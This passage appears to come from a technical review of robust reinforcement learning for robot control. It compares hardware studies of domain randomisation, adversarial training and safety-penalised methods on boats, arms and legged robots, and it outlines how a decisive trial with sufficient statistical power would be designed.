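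Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, matched field runs of a 1.35-metre boat with simulated runs under 14 kinds of disturbance. The boat, which collects floating waste, reached its targets with centimetre-level accuracy. The comparison measures the gap between a policy's simulated and real performance, not the benefit of a training method, but it helps to locate the cause of the gap. The main cause was an inaccurate model of the thrusters and their electronics. Batista and colleagues measured the signals and found that a proprietary controller limited how quickly the thrust command could change.

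### Hardware comparisons with a baseline

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) tested robot arms, and *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested a race car and a four-legged robot. Both used domain randomisation as their main baseline. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) compared its method with ordinary training and domain randomisation on a real Unitree A1. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal before and after retraining.

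| Study | Robot and task | Trials | Baseline | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Poppy Ergo Jr arms, reaching and pushing | 125 per method and setting | Uniform randomisation | Similar or better, with less spread |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unitree A1, standing and walking | 50 per policy | Ordinary training and domain randomisation | Better than ordinary training; worse than randomisation at walking |
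| Shi and colleagues | ANYmal, walking | Success or failure at each attack size | Same policy before retraining | Resisted attacks that had toppled it |
| As and colleagues | Race car and Unitree Go1 | 5 and 10 per policy | Domain randomisation | Met safety limits that randomisation exceeded |

Mehta and colleagues kept the usual parameter ranges but changed how often training used each value. They trained a second network to distinguish runs in a randomised simulator from runs in the default one. The algorithm then uses values that make this distinction easy more often, because the policy probably handles them badly. Once the policy handles those values well, the algorithm shifts to others. On the real arms, the researchers also changed the motor torque or the friction of the pushed puck. The baseline used the same robot, parameter ranges and number of trained policies.

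The method of Zhang and colleagues needs only the nominal simulator. If the simulator's parameters change by at most α, the expected next value falls by at most about α|g|, where g is the gradient of that value with respect to the parameters. The algorithm subtracts a similar penalty from every value estimate, and allows larger errors in the parameters that affect the value most. The approximation holds only for small errors.

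On the real A1, the penalised policy stood up, while one from ordinary training did not. On the walking task, the ordinary policy hardly moved its legs. The penalised policy moved all four but performed far worse than in simulation. The domain-randomised policy did better, but it had trained with sensor delays of up to 40 milliseconds, whereas the penalised policy had trained with none. The domain-randomised policy's advantage may have come from modelling the delay rather than from randomisation itself.

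Shi and colleagues tested a walking policy that had already performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held underground. Their simulated adversary could change the operator's speed commands by up to 0.5 metres a second, falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. Any two of these attacks together toppled the robot, but no single one did.

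Tests on the real ANYmal used only the false commands and orientation errors. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, but not with a limit of 2 degrees. Errors of almost 3 degrees had been measured in normal walking, so the larger limit was realistic. In a related simulation, a robot using a simpler policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons still fell when an adversary chose pushes within the same limit. Random sampling had missed dangerous sequences because it rarely produces several badly timed pushes in a row.

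They then retrained the competition policy in simulation, using the adversary in 5 per cent of the runs and ordinary random disturbances in the rest. On the real robot, the new policy resisted fresh attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the old policy had lost it. Retraining did little harm to speed control in simulation, where the average speed error rose by at most 0.008 metres a second on any terrain tested. This is the clearest hardware evidence that an adversary can find and help repair a weakness that randomisation missed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the adversary and how much from additional training.

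SPiDR changes a safety limit instead of the reward. The designer defines a cost for unsafe behaviour and a budget that its expected discounted total must not exceed. The algorithm runs several randomised simulators from the same state and action and measures the variance v(s, a) of their predicted next states. It then trains with the cost

c(s, a) + λ v(s, a),

where λ sets the degree of caution. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree.

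SPiDR's safety guarantee depends on a Wasserstein bound like those discussed earlier, and holds only if the penalty covers the extra cost that model mismatch could cause on the plant. For bounded mismatch, As and colleagues prove that a suitable λ exists, but choosing it correctly requires knowledge of the plant. If every simulator leaves out the same motor delay, they may all agree on a wrong prediction, which would make the penalty too small.

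On both real robots, SPiDR stayed within the safety budget, while domain randomisation exceeded it even though it had met the same budget in simulation. The race car also performed better with SPiDR, because the policy trained with domain randomisation drove too fast and often overshot its target. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm, the safety result was the same. Of the four hardware studies, this study gives the strongest support for adding pessimism to domain randomisation. It does not test the alternating game of Pinto and colleagues, because SPiDR has no trained adversary.

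### Other explanations for the gains

Unequal tuning is one possible explanation for the poor result of RAMU, an earlier robust method, in the Go1 experiment. RAMU followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, but it ran with its default settings, so the result is little evidence of how well it could do with careful tuning. Adversarial methods are also harder to tune than ordinary ones because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, a high return during training may be due to a weak adversary and a low one to a weak policy. They avoided this problem by choosing settings on separate tests with altered mass and friction.

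Whether adversarial training helps can also depend on the adversary's strength and reward. In one simulated spacecraft task, Mehta and colleagues allowed engine strengths so low that landing was almost impossible. Their algorithm kept selecting those cases and trained poor policies. Shi and colleagues found that an adversary rewarded with the negative of the walking reward learned to make the robot walk badly instead of making it fall. A fall ended the run with no further reward, which lowered the return less than prolonged bad walking did. A policy trained only against such an adversary could have a good worst-case return and still be easy to topple.

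Differences between training runs matter too. The 125 trials per setting on the robot arms came from only five policies per method, each tested on 25 targets. If the success rates of policies from the same method have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two methods is at least 6.3 points, however many times the researchers test each policy. A gain of 10 points could then easily be due to chance in which policies were trained.

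Better simulators or simpler changes to training might produce the same gains. Bolt, the two-legged robot in the first section, needed a simulator with accurate joint friction and motor delay. If an adversary's pushes happen to protect against a delay missing from the simulator, measuring the delay may work better. Random pushes with the same force limit might also help. Comparing SPiDR with plain domain randomisation trained on a stricter safety budget, so that both are equally cautious, would show whether penalising disagreement between simulators is better than being cautious everywhere.

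### What a decisive trial would look like

A decisive trial would use one robot and one simulator whose motor response, friction and delay had already been fitted to measurements. Researchers would train policies in four ways: without variation, with domain randomisation, with randomisation plus random pushes, and with randomisation plus an adversary limited to pushes of the same size. Every method would get the same amount of simulation and the same number of tuning attempts. Tuning would use a second simulator or another robot, so that the test results could not influence the settings.

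Testing a single robot on a dry floor covers only one set of dynamics, so a worst-case method may show no benefit there even if it works as intended. The researchers should fix a range of payloads, floors, battery levels and motor faults in advance, including some outside the training ranges. They should report performance in the worst condition as well as the average, count falls separately from return, and include the unmodified robot to measure how much performance robust training gives up there. The operator should run the policies in random order without knowing which method produced each one.

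The trial would also need many separately trained policies. Suppose robots fall in 20 per cent of runs with domain randomisation and 10 per cent with adversarial training, and that the fall rate varies between policies trained by the same method with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 25 runs per policy, the researchers would need about 24 policies per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing just these two methods would take 1,200 runs, or ten hours of walking at 30 seconds per run, not counting repairs.
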